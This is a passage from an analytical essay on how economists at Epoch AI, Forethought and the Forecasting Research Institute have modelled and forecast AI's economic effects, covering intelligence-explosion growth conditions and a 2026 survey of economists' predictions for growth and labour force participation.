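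The numbers are only illustrative, but Trammell describes the same three outcomes. Which one occurs depends on how fast the ceiling rises, which hardly anyone has studied. Past data on algorithms and research spending are still useful. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, his model rules out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If they have improved faster, the usual model predicts an explosion, but in Trammell's model one may or may not occur.

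Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. One is the need for sequential experiments, which he had studied at Stanford. More chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. The other is that researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. This second problem should be easier for AI systems than for people, since a new copy can start with all of an existing copy's knowledge. Trammell expects a large one-off rise in the ceiling when machines replace human researchers, but he sees no reason for it to become infinite.

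Trammell grants AI researchers several advantages that weaken the practical conclusion. Individual systems could become better at choosing experiments, which would speed up research even if the number of systems stayed the same. They would not leave to start rival companies. Developers might eventually make them think in more varied ways than a human team of the same size, although at present copies of one model tend to share the same biases. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he claims that the usual evidence for one, and especially for its date, is incomplete. Davidson and several academic economists argue, against him, that feedback between fields of research could make growth explosive.

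Trammell also proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measure their progress over a fixed time. Fixing the time helps separate the effect of crowding from the fact that later improvements are harder to find. The researchers would then look for the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and test how far that point moves when the agents have better coordination tools.

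The results could count against Trammell in two ways. Progress might speed up by the same proportion with every doubling of the number of agents, even in very large groups, which would show no sign of a ceiling. Or there might be a ceiling that causes no delay, because modest spending on coordination raises it as fast as the number of agents grows. The first result would be hard to establish, since a test with 10,000 agents cannot rule out a ceiling at a million. The experiment would also understate the delay from steps that have to happen in sequence, because a small model takes far less time to train than a leading one.

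### Workers and chip supplies

Two other 2026 projects, both listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, used more conventional economic data. In August, Epoch and the polling company Ipsos published a survey of 1,106 employed American adults. One in five said AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor. With a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 2.4 percentage points. The answers concern tasks, so they don't show how many people lost jobs or income. None of the survey's three authors was among the economists described above.

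Carey estimated in October that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. An economist can use these tables to count the chips in a car's components as well as those the carmaker buys directly, and then estimate what would happen if supplies from Taiwan stopped.

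### From the job advertisement to the 2026 agenda

The 2026 work most closely matches the project on the economics of compute, one of three in Epoch's 2024 advertisement for an economist. Juniewicz measured investment and chip flows, and Josh You estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. That work resembles the example in the advertisement, but You was already on staff and it did not depend on hiring an economist.

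There has been less progress on wages. The Ipsos survey is relevant but does not measure pay. On Patel's podcast, Trammell discussed workers' future share of national income and pointed out that even highly automated products depend on people further back in the supply chain. Capital receives only about half of the income from US computers and electronics when all suppliers are counted. After full automation, it could receive all the income from some products.

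The effect on the whole economy then depends on what people buy. If they soon had enough machine-made goods, they might spend most of their money on services they want from a human, such as live singing. Trammell doubts this. He compared the idea to the reasoning of a medieval Mongolian who imagines a future with more horses, yogurt and yurts, and concludes that people will spend the rest of their wealth on singers. New goods appeared instead, and Trammell expects the same to happen again. His argument is about what would determine wages and is not the study of employment and wages that Epoch had advertised.

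None of the main 2026 reports presents a successor to GATE, the advertised integrated assessment model. Trammell's equation could become part of one, but it describes only research and leaves out the investment and production that GATE models. The *GATE* team had also hoped to help fill a gap in the field by comparing economic models' past predictions with what happened, but the economics reports Epoch published between May and October 2026 include no such comparison.

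Epoch AI began as a group that collected data, and GATE was the exception, so Trammell's team doesn't deserve most of the credit for the turn to measurement. In 2025, before Trammell or Carey joined, Epoch AI published 36 short data analyses and 37 newsletter articles. One of the most popular was an earlier study of AI prices, in which Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman improved on this work with more recent models and a more precise average. The departure of GATE's main designers also made another large model less likely, whoever replaced them.

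Better data would probably have pushed any group in the same direction. When Epoch started work on GATE, AI was too small a part of the economy to show up much in national statistics. By early 2026, according to Juniewicz's figures, investment in data centres, hardware and networking had doubled to 1.4% of US GDP. The gap her team found in the accounts was close to zero in 2022, so even an excellent national accounts economist would have had little to report then.

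Demand for these measurements was also growing outside Epoch. A month before the Nvidia report, three Federal Reserve economists wrote that AI's contribution to growth was hard to measure because the national accounts have no separate line for AI and much of the equipment is imported, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, told Patel that the field needed a Manhattan Project for data. The price report also quickly drew interest from economists, including Tabarrok (2026), who called it amazing in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* and used it to argue that freely available models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to.

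The new staff most clearly influenced Epoch's choice of questions. The Nvidia report began with the observation that computer investment and net computer imports were rising almost in step. Explaining this took a detailed knowledge of national accounting that Epoch's earlier publications had not needed. Juniewicz was already at Epoch, so Trammell and Carey deserve only part of the credit. The report on parallel research depended much more on Trammell, who brought the question with him from Stanford. That report is theoretical, so in that case hiring an economist moved Epoch away from measurement.

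## Forethought's joint papers with academic economists

In a 2026 paper, Tom Davidson of Forethought, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek disagreed with Trammell, arguing that feedback between fields of research could make growth explosive. Halperin and Korinek have university posts, Houlden was once a predoctoral fellow at the Global Priorities Institute, and none of the three is on Forethought's staff. Forethought mostly worked with economists as co-authors, reviewers and affiliates, whereas Epoch AI hired them.

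### Two organisations called Forethought

The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research operated from 2018 to 2024, according to EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*. The philosopher William MacAskill founded it as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it worked closely with the Global Priorities Institute. It promoted academic research, largely by supporting graduate students. PhilJobs' *The Global Priorities Fellowship* advertised five places from September 2019 for doctoral and master's students, each worth £5,000 a year. Open Philanthropy gave the foundation £278,488.

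Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* lists 37 people in the 2022 cohort, and about half of them were studying economics. Most of these economists worked on subjects such as development, taxation or discrimination, and only a few of their biographies mention AI or automation. But Halperin was in that cohort, and so was Nicholas Emery-Xu, who co-wrote the paper on AI-augmented research with Tamay Besiroglu.

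MacAskill, Davidson, Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded today's Forethought in mid-2024 and announced it in March 2025. They used the old foundation to get their operations started and kept part of its name because they couldn't find one they liked better. The foundation supported students in many fields, while the new group does its own research on how the world should handle a transition to very advanced AI. The new group therefore shouldn't get credit for the foundation's fellows, although Halperin's link with MacAskill's projects goes back to the foundation.

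The founders planned to keep the organization small. At the launch they had enough money from two wealthy donors to last until about March 2026, and they wanted another $1–2 million.

### Staff with economics training

Forethought's *About us* page lists 14 staff, nine of them in research posts. At least two studied economics at graduate level. Max Dalton, the director, has a master's degree in economics and specialised in the economics of technological change, according to his Forethought profile. Hazel Browne, a research fellow, studied mathematics at the University of Sydney and then economics at the London School of Economics and MIT, according to Forethought.

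Neither has a job title in economics. Davidson, who did not train as an economist, has written far more about growth than either of them. Forethought describes its staff as "generalists from lots of different backgrounds" in *Forethought*, a MATS page for applicants to a research training programme.

Forethought lists its affiliates separately from its team. Trammell is probably an affiliate, because his profile on Forethought's website gives his employers as Epoch AI and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and mentions no post at Forethought. He commented on a draft of Davidson's September 2026 article on data, as did Daniel Carey and Anson Ho of Epoch. Economists who disagree with Davidson can therefore criticise his work before it comes out, but they don't decide what he publishes.

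### Odds for three feedback loops

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* was a forerunner of the 2026 paper. Davidson, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, published it as a rough note in March 2025. They assumed that AI already does all the work of improving AI and asked whether progress would then speed up.

Their test uses r, the number of times output doubles when total input doubles. Growth accelerates whenever r is above 1. In their example, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output a year, and people reinvest a tenth of the output, so inputs grow 1% a year. If doubling the inputs only doubles the output, r is 1 and growth stays at 1%. If it quadruples the output, r is 2, and growth rises to 2%, then to 4% after the next doubling.

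Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill considered three loops:

| Loop | What AI improves | Estimated r | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, synthetic data and other software | About 1, perhaps slightly higher | About 50% |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the machines that make them | Comfortably above 1 | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building the factories | Robustly above 1 | About 80% |

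They thought software and chip technology together had about a 75% chance of sustaining acceleration, and all three loops together about 90%. These odds don't account for regulation or a decision to slow down, so the actual chance that progress accelerates is lower.

The evidence on software was mixed. Epoch's estimates of r, none of which were for modern language models, were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for problem solvers.

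The estimate for chips relied on several judgements. An earlier report by Davidson implied an r of about 5 for all the inputs to hardware research. In the note, Davidson and his co-authors cut this to 3, assuming that human thought makes up 60% of those inputs. They then doubled it to 6, because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, and lowered it to 4 because the easiest discoveries come first. They reduced it again, by an unspecified amount, because some experts think chips are nearing physical limits. They gave this loop only a 65% chance even though their estimate was far above 1, which suggests that they didn't trust the estimate much.

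The note contains no derivation. It credits forthcoming mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, so economists were already involved when Forethought published the informal version.

### When automated research accelerates

The condition for software follows from the growth equation in the first section, dA/dt = A^φ L^λ. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. As in the illustration of Trammell's ceiling, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so L doubles whenever A does. Putting A in place of L, and leaving out a constant, gives:

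dA/dt = A^φ A^λ = A^(λ+φ)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = A^(λ+φ−1)

If λ + φ is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves; if the sum is below 1, growth slows down, even though AI is doing all the research. This is equivalent to testing whether r > 1, because r equals λ/(1−φ) in this model. For the whole US economy, r is roughly 0.3, so an explosion would require AI software to be much easier to improve than the average technology.

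The table shows what happens when φ is 0.5.

| λ | r | Growth rate after A doubles once | Growth rate after A doubles ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | About 7% higher | Twice as high |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | About 7% lower | Half as high |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, so an r of 1.2 or 0.8 changes the growth rate quite gradually. But the difference matters in the long run. When λ is 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, so all the doublings together take only 15 times as long as the first. If the first takes three months, A becomes infinite in less than four years, whereas it never does when λ is 0.4.

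The date is very sensitive to λ. If λ is 0.525, then r is 1.05, and growth still accelerates, but A takes more than 14 years to become infinite. Estimates of r for software are far too imprecise to distinguish 1.05 from 1.2.

Forethought expects progress to level off as software approaches physical limits, so the size of an explosion depends on how far away those limits are.

### The speed and size of a software intelligence explosion

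Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate the speed and size of a software intelligence explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which Forethought published in August 2025. In such an explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, without more chips. Davidson and Houlden thought it about 60% likely that one would fit more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than a year, and about 20% likely that it would fit more than ten.

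Their central estimate of r was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It is higher than some of Epoch's figures because it includes improvements in what AI can do as well as in how efficiently it runs. They also lowered the estimate to account for limited computing power. The low end of the range is well below the threshold, which means progress would slow down even if AI took over all software research, though it might jump at first.

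The distance to the limits was even harder to estimate. Davidson interviewed people about how far AI could improve on the efficiency of the human brain, then asked others to review the results. Replying to a comment on the paper, he called these estimates especially speculative and accepted that the true uncertainty was much larger than the simulations allowed for. He said a wider range would be fair and would give more weight to very dramatic explosions. It would presumably also give more weight to small ones, so the 20% figure could be too high or too low.

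### A network of research sectors

The equation above has one sector and one loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. The NBER issued the paper as a working paper.

Two sectors are enough to show why this matters. Suppose AI does all software research and part of the research on chips, while the number of human researchers stays fixed. Better software and better chips both increase the amount of research that AI can do. In a simple version of the model, growth then accelerates if:

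r for software + (share of chip research automated × r for chips) > 1

The next table uses r = 0.8 for software, which is too low to cause an explosion by itself, and r = 4 for chips, a rough value from the March note.

| Share of chip research automated | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | Growth slows |
| 5% | 1.0 | Growth stays steady |
| 20% | 1.6 | Growth accelerates |

The numbers are only illustrative, and the simple version assumes that better chips replace old ones immediately. When AI does all the research in both sectors, this version reduces to the rule in Forethought's March note, which added up the r values. A network model also covers partial automation and sectors that help each other to different degrees.

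Davidson and his co-authors added a second channel, in which higher output pays for more research. GATE has a similar loop. Suppose that for every 1% improvement in software, higher output pays for 0.1% more chips. AI research then grows 1.1% instead of 1%, so an r of 0.95 has the same effect as an r of about 1.05 with a fixed stock of chips. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns to research.

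They then ran a simple simulation, with values based on trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. The assumption that AI does all software research is demanding. The 5% is less so, since GATE started with 10% of the world's tasks already automated. The six years also depend on returns to research that nobody has measured well, and the one-sector example shows how much a small change in r can shift such a date.

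Davidson and colleagues show that the result survives bottlenecks if AI takes over additional tasks fast enough. Speed matters because, as Ben Jones argued, the steps AI can't do set the pace of a research project. Whether AI will take over tasks that quickly depends on how the technology develops, which growth theory can't predict.

### Limited computing power

The most serious objection is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in a software intelligence explosion they don't get much more of it. Davidson and Daniel Eth considered this problem, along with the months it takes to train each new system, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* in March 2025. They concluded that both obstacles would slow progress but an explosion was still plausible. Allowing for limited experiments, they put r between 0.5 and 2.

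Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill were more pessimistic in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used a leading lab's growth rates of 1.1 for software, 1.3 for research computing and 0.85 for researchers. If computing has a weight of two thirds in research, total research input grows at about 1.15, and r is just under 1. But computing is fixed in a software intelligence explosion, so only the researchers' third can grow, which cuts the effective r to about 0.3.

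The result depends mainly on the weight given to computing. With a weight of two thirds, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total research input by only 26%. If researchers could get by with fewer or smaller experiments, the weight would be lower and r would fall less. Ho and Whitfill proposed investigating this by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much of past software progress came from better data.

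The estimates of r have a related weakness. Some new algorithms work well only in large training runs, so part of what looks like software progress may depend on growing computing power. Davidson conceded this in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He wrote that if algorithms would have improved only half as fast with fixed training compute, the estimate of r halves, and this could very plausibly block the explosion. His central estimate would fall from 1.2 to 0.6.

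This seems a bigger concession than its place in the article suggests. Davidson puts it in brackets because he considers it a limit on computing, and the article is about data. The article's title is accurate only for data.

### Limited data and skill

In that article, Davidson mainly argues that data shortages would delay an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Sceptics say that AI systems need millions of examples to learn a job, and that nobody could quickly collect these for the whole economy. Davidson expects AI researchers to invent learning methods that need no more examples than a person does. His reason, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports, is that humans already learn from so little data. Once those methods exist, a thousand people in each occupation could record their work for four months, yielding about 300 years of experience.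 In competitive industries, he guesses, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

He also considered two ways AI research could run short of data. AI might be worse at using methods it invents than today's methods, because people have written millions of pages about today's methods but would have written none about the new ones. And once AI surpasses the best human experts, companies can no longer improve the training data by paying those experts for demonstrations, so AI would have to produce better examples itself.

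Davidson would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. He argues that they make every step harder by roughly the same amount. If successive steps would have taken 10, 9 and 8 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 15, 13.5 and 12 months, and progress still accelerates. This argument works if the handicap is constant. But if each new method is harder to learn without human help than the last, the growing difficulty should be included in φ, the exponent for how existing ideas affect the search for new ones, and a low enough φ stops the acceleration. Davidson gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, such as AI gradually getting better at learning from few examples, but has no measurements of it.

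Another objection concerns the L in the equation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. That is hard to believe, because some discoveries need ability that a large group of beginners doesn't have. The paper's alternative model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how cheaply AI does them. Cheaper copies of a mediocre AI researcher then help only with the tasks that researcher can do. The objection applies especially to Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r, which treats gains in ability as equivalent to having more researchers.

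### The current strength of the loops

Two economists connected with Forethought have since tried to find out whether an explosion has already begun. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on the network model. Halperin and Trammell are among its co-authors. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, provided funding and administrative support, and Houlden, Korinek and Ho commented on the paper.

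Cunningham and his co-authors start from elasticities, which measure how many per cent one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Their basic condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

(effect of existing algorithms on new ones) + (effect of algorithms on AI capabilities × effect of capabilities on new algorithms) > 1

In the one-sector model, the first term is φ and the second is λ, so this is the same condition. The longer form separates links that researchers could measure individually. It also shows that the answer can change, for instance if a shortage of computing power weakens the last link.

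For a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculated that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the increase has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, or about three fifths of what is needed. This effect has been getting stronger, and the researchers don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

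This is consistent with the six-year simulation, which begins with AI doing all software research, while the 9% describes the present, when people still do part of it. The new estimate is a more useful guide to current conditions, and AI companies could improve it. The paper calls on them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

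### What the economists changed

The economists did not make Forethought's claim more cautious. In March 2025, the group put the odds that software alone could sustain acceleration at about even. In the 2026 paper, growth becomes explosive within six years with only slight automation outside software, and explosive growth is possible even if software research alone could not sustain acceleration.

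The economists changed the form of the claim more than its direction. Forethought's note gave probabilities that readers could not easily check. The joint paper gives a condition, so anyone who doubts the result can say which loop they think is too weak. Critics have used this approach to argue the opposite case, as Ho and Whitfill did with r. The economists also connected the argument to spending and output, which the note had covered only through qualitative remarks about robots and chip factories.

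The economists did more than refine a forecaster's idea. Halperin and Houlden were working on the mathematics before the note came out, and the test comes from semi-endogenous growth theory, which Davidson had learned from economists' papers. It is unclear how the four co-authors divided the work.

The economists' involvement is moderately good evidence that the reasoning is sound. Halperin and Korinek don't depend on Forethought for a living, and Halperin had won a prize for an argument against short AI timelines. But Halperin had held a fellowship from the earlier foundation and Korinek had reviewed Davidson's work since 2021, so neither was an outsider persuaded by the argument. Their involvement also provides little evidence for the values of λ and φ, the least certain part, because economists aren't trained to judge how fast AI research gets harder.

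### Economics in Forethought's agenda

Economics makes up a small part of Forethought's work, perhaps a fifth. Forethought's *Donate* page highlights five pieces of work from its first year, when it published more than 20 papers. One of them, Eth and Davidson's paper on software, is mainly about growth. The others cover the challenges an intelligence explosion could bring, the use of AI to seize power, AI tools that might reduce catastrophic risks, and how to reach an especially good future. The piece on the challenges of an intelligence explosion relies on a forecast of very fast technological progress, but most of it concerns the consequences.

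Forethought offers to supervise research through MATS on topics including the speed of AI progress, the governance of space and making deals with AI systems. Its posts on the EA Forum in spring 2026 were mostly about ethics, AI behaviour and how AI could help people reason.

Even Davidson has moved towards other subjects. By my count, 11 of the 13 articles that Forethought lists under his name for 2025 are about the pace of AI progress or economic growth. Of the seven listed for 2026, only the article on data is about either subject, and four of the others are about how AI systems should behave. The list leaves out his paper with Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, so it understates his work on economics that year.

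## The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists

Like Forethought, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote with economists, but it also paid many more for their predictions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., March 2026) surveyed 69 economists and several other groups on what would happen to the US economy by 2030 and 2050.

### The economists who wrote it

Ezra Karger, joint first author with the institute's Otto Kuusela, is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Karger's CV lists a 2021 doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago and, since 2022, the roles of cofounder and research director of the institute. Karger has also advised Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, since 2023.

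Five economists joined from other universities: Jason Abaluck of Yale, Kevin Bryan of Toronto, Basil Halperin of Virginia, Todd Jones of Mississippi State and Philip Trammell, whom the paper lists at Stanford. The other authors were Connacher Murphy, also at Stanford; six more of the institute's staff; and Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist known for research on what makes forecasters accurate. The Chicago Fed published the paper in its own series, with a note that Karger and colleagues do not speak for the bank.

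Karger and colleagues don't say who wrote which question, but the choice of questions suggests that the economists had much influence. The 2023 survey by AI Impacts had left out adoption, but this one covered GDP, productivity, wealth, labour's share of income and the effects of six policies. Its main measure of jobs was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who work or are looking for work. This rate falls when people give up looking, a loss that the unemployment rate misses because it excludes them.

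### Who took part

The respondents were economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the American public, and "superforecasters" (people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments). Most results group company staff and policy researchers together as "AI experts".

To qualify for the survey, an economist needed a doctorate in economics or a related field, a job as an economist, and either 300 citations or a post at one of the top 100 institutions. The institute looked for candidates in publications on AI, growth and technology, lists of event speakers, and the staff of leading departments. It also invited well-known economists, including every living Nobel laureate it could reach. It wanted 50 people from each of three categories, and ended up with 24 who worked on AI, 43 who worked on growth or technology, and two in the well-known category.

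The Forecasting Research Institute approached 4,866 economists and AI experts, of whom 147 (3%) finished the survey. It kept 121 after removing those who did not meet its criteria. The survey took about eight hours on average, and the institute paid experts $100 an hour. People who accept such an offer may well be more interested in AI than their colleagues, or have more time, but it is hard to say which way that would shift their forecasts.

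The economists who took part were younger, less experienced, more often male, more often European and less published in leading journals than those the institute had approached. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to respondents whose experience level or continent was under-represented, which made little difference to most results. But the weights can't correct for differences in interest in AI, which wasn't measured. Karger and colleagues call the group "leading economists" in the institute's summary, which seems too strong because about two fifths had fewer than 1,000 citations.

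### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents first assigned a probability to each of three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. The table shows the economists' average answers and some of the examples respondents read.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated labs quickly improve technologies such as solar cells | AI does years of research in months or days |
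| Freelance software jobs | AI can do half of those that take a person a day | AI can do almost all of those that take up to five days | AI outperforms every freelance engineer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Can work in any home or factory |
| Economists' probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

An ability counts only if AI can do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios do not cover adoption, so the rapid scenario could occur even if regulators prevented most of the technology from being used.

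Respondents then gave an overall forecast for each economic measure, based on everything they believed about AI and the rest of the economy. They also gave conditional forecasts, in which they assumed that one of the scenarios had come true. Readers can therefore distinguish respondents who doubt that AI will improve from those who doubt that better AI would change much.

### What the groups predicted

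The economists' median overall forecast was growth of 2.5% a year, both in the five years to 2030 and in the late 2040s. Assuming rapid AI progress, they forecast 3.5% a year for the late 2040s. They expected labour force participation to fall from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 58.3% in 2050, or to 55% if progress was rapid.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
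| Respondents | 69 | 52 | 38 | 401 |
| Average probability of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Growth to 2030, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth to 2030, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth in late 2040s, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth in late 2040s, if rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation in 2050, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
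| Participation in 2050, if rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The groups barely differ on economic growth to 2030. The largest gap is between economists and AI experts on the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly, with median forecasts of 3.5% and 5.3% a year. An economy doubles in about 20 years at the first rate and about 13 at the second. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, and a quarter of them forecast 10% or more. But every group's median is far below the 30% that Davidson considered in 2021.

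The economists expected the gains from rapid progress to be very uneven. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than in the overall forecast, but the economists' median forecast for a typical household's income is only about 7% higher, at $100,000 instead of roughly $93,000 in 2023 dollars. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

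Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario. They subtract the 55% labor force participation expected in 2050 after rapid progress from the 59.2% expected after slow progress. Applied to about 270 million adults, the difference of 4.2 percentage points is 11 million people, which they round down. They thus assume that AI displaces nobody in the slow scenario, even though it could improve a great deal between 2030 and 2050 after a slow start. For that reason, their estimate is probably too low.

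The economists also differed from the public about policy. About 72% of them supported retraining for displaced workers, but only 14% supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. The economists expected the guarantee to raise participation more than any of the other five policies, so they must have had other objections to it.

### Why large advances can go with ordinary growth

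The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, and still expected growth close to the 2.4% a year of the previous five years. Their conditional forecasts show how these fit together. For the years to 2030, their medians were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. Weighting these by the probabilities gives:

(0.39 × 2.0%) + (0.47 × 2.6%) + (0.14 × 3.3%) ≈ 2.5%

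Averaging medians is only a rough check, but the result matches the overall forecast. It also shows that the forecast is low because the economists expect rapid AI progress to add little growth, not because they doubt that rapid progress will happen. If they doubled their probability of rapid progress to 28% and lowered the probability of slow progress by the same amount, the average would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. If they kept the 14% but expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the average would rise to about 6%.

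There is some evidence that economists respond this way. The institute also runs a monthly panel of experts, which answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but also expected 2.5% growth to 2030. For the late 2040s, the panel's economists expected 3%, half a point more than those in the main survey.

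The economists' most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Others expected trade wars, an ageing population and lower immigration to offset part of the gain, or thought shortages of energy, chips and data centres would limit it. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

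These are good reasons to expect little change by 2030. They explain the forecast for the late 2040s less well, because by then businesses would have had 15 to 20 years to adopt systems that outperform people at most work. An economist who expects only 3.5% growth then has to believe in very long delays or lasting bottlenecks, such as the research steps that Ben Jones thinks AI can't speed up. The growth models of Epoch AI and Forethought also allow for bottlenecks, but in those models AI can take over the remaining tasks quickly enough to overcome them.

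The economists' overall forecast is also more unusual than it looks, because it combines faster growth than official forecasters expect with a much smaller share of adults in the labour force. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison put growth to 2030 at 1.9–2.1%, and the two that extend to the late 2040s give 1.3% and 1.6%. The Congressional Budget Office expects labour force participation of about 62% in 2050, nearly four points above the economists' figure.

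### Limits of the long-range forecasts

The scenarios describe AI in 2030 but not after, so anyone forecasting the economy of 2050 had to decide what AI would do in the following 20 years. Of two people who both assumed rapid progress, one might have pictured systems that stay roughly at the level described, and the other systems that keep improving themselves. The survey gives no way to tell which of these a forecaster assumed.

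Respondents also saw information that could have influenced their answers. The survey prominently displayed past values of each measure, and Karger and colleagues accept that forecasters may have stayed too close to them. Before giving probabilities for the three scenarios, respondents read that experts in an earlier survey had given them average probabilities of 30%, 48% and 22%. The economists gave moderate progress 47%, almost the same as the earlier 48%, but gave rapid progress a lower probability than the experts had.

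*Groupthink*, a critique on Substack, praises the study's transparency but calls its scenarios too optimistic about AI. The monthly panel suggests that experts were moving in the opposite direction by the time the survey closed at the end of February 2026. Survey respondents could have answered as early as October 2025, so the 14% figure is a poor guide to what economists think now.

The medians also don't show how uncertain the economists were. Assuming rapid progress, the typical economist gave an 80% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be between 1% and 7%. Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' forecasts for that scenario and found about a one in seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050. A government that planned only for the median of 55% would ignore the most damaging outcomes.

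The institute plans to check the forecasts against what happens, which is an advantage over models that give no dates. But only one scenario can come true. If AI progress to 2030 is moderate, nobody will be able to score the forecasts that assume rapid progress, which matter most to people worried about transformative AI.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

In October 2025, as the survey was starting, the economist Tom Cunningham's *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* called for more forecasts of AI's economic impact. A month later, Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* compared existing forecasts and concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about what a given level of AI would do to the economy.

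Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting up the variance, or spread, of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84% of it came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* quotes a thread that attributes about 5% of the variance to disagreement about AI, but nearly all of that 5% is each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

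The 0.3% is too low for a different reason. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about economics. Economists disagreed widely on this, with the middle half putting the chance of slow progress anywhere from 17% to 60%. But they expected growth to differ by only 0.6 points between slow and moderate progress, so moving from one end of that range to the other changes the growth forecast by about a quarter of a point. By comparison, the middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario spans 1.6 points, from 2.9% to 4.5%. So the disagreement among these economists does seem to be mostly about economics.

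Cunningham could still be right about the wider debate. People who expect explosive growth generally imagine AI much more capable than the rapid scenario describes, and few of them seem to have been in the sample. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may not capture the most extreme beliefs about AI. An economist who expects 4% growth and a forecaster who expects 30% may mean different things by "rapid".

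Cunningham now works at METR, which tests AI systems and supported the 2026 paper on recursive self-improvement. According to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, he works on measures of AI ability and models of AI improving itself. It also says that he has a doctorate from the London School of Economics and worked on OpenAI's economic research team. According to METR's *Joel Becker*, Becker, a former member of the technical staff, also came from academic economics and worked on evaluation methods. METR has therefore used economists largely to study what AI can do, and Cunningham thinks the economic forecasts depend on that question.

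## Competition for economists from AI companies and governments

Tom Cunningham went from OpenAI to METR, but the best-known moves of 2026 were to AI companies and government. Several of the few senior economists who already worked on transformative AI made these moves, including two who had reviewed or co-written the forecasting groups' papers.

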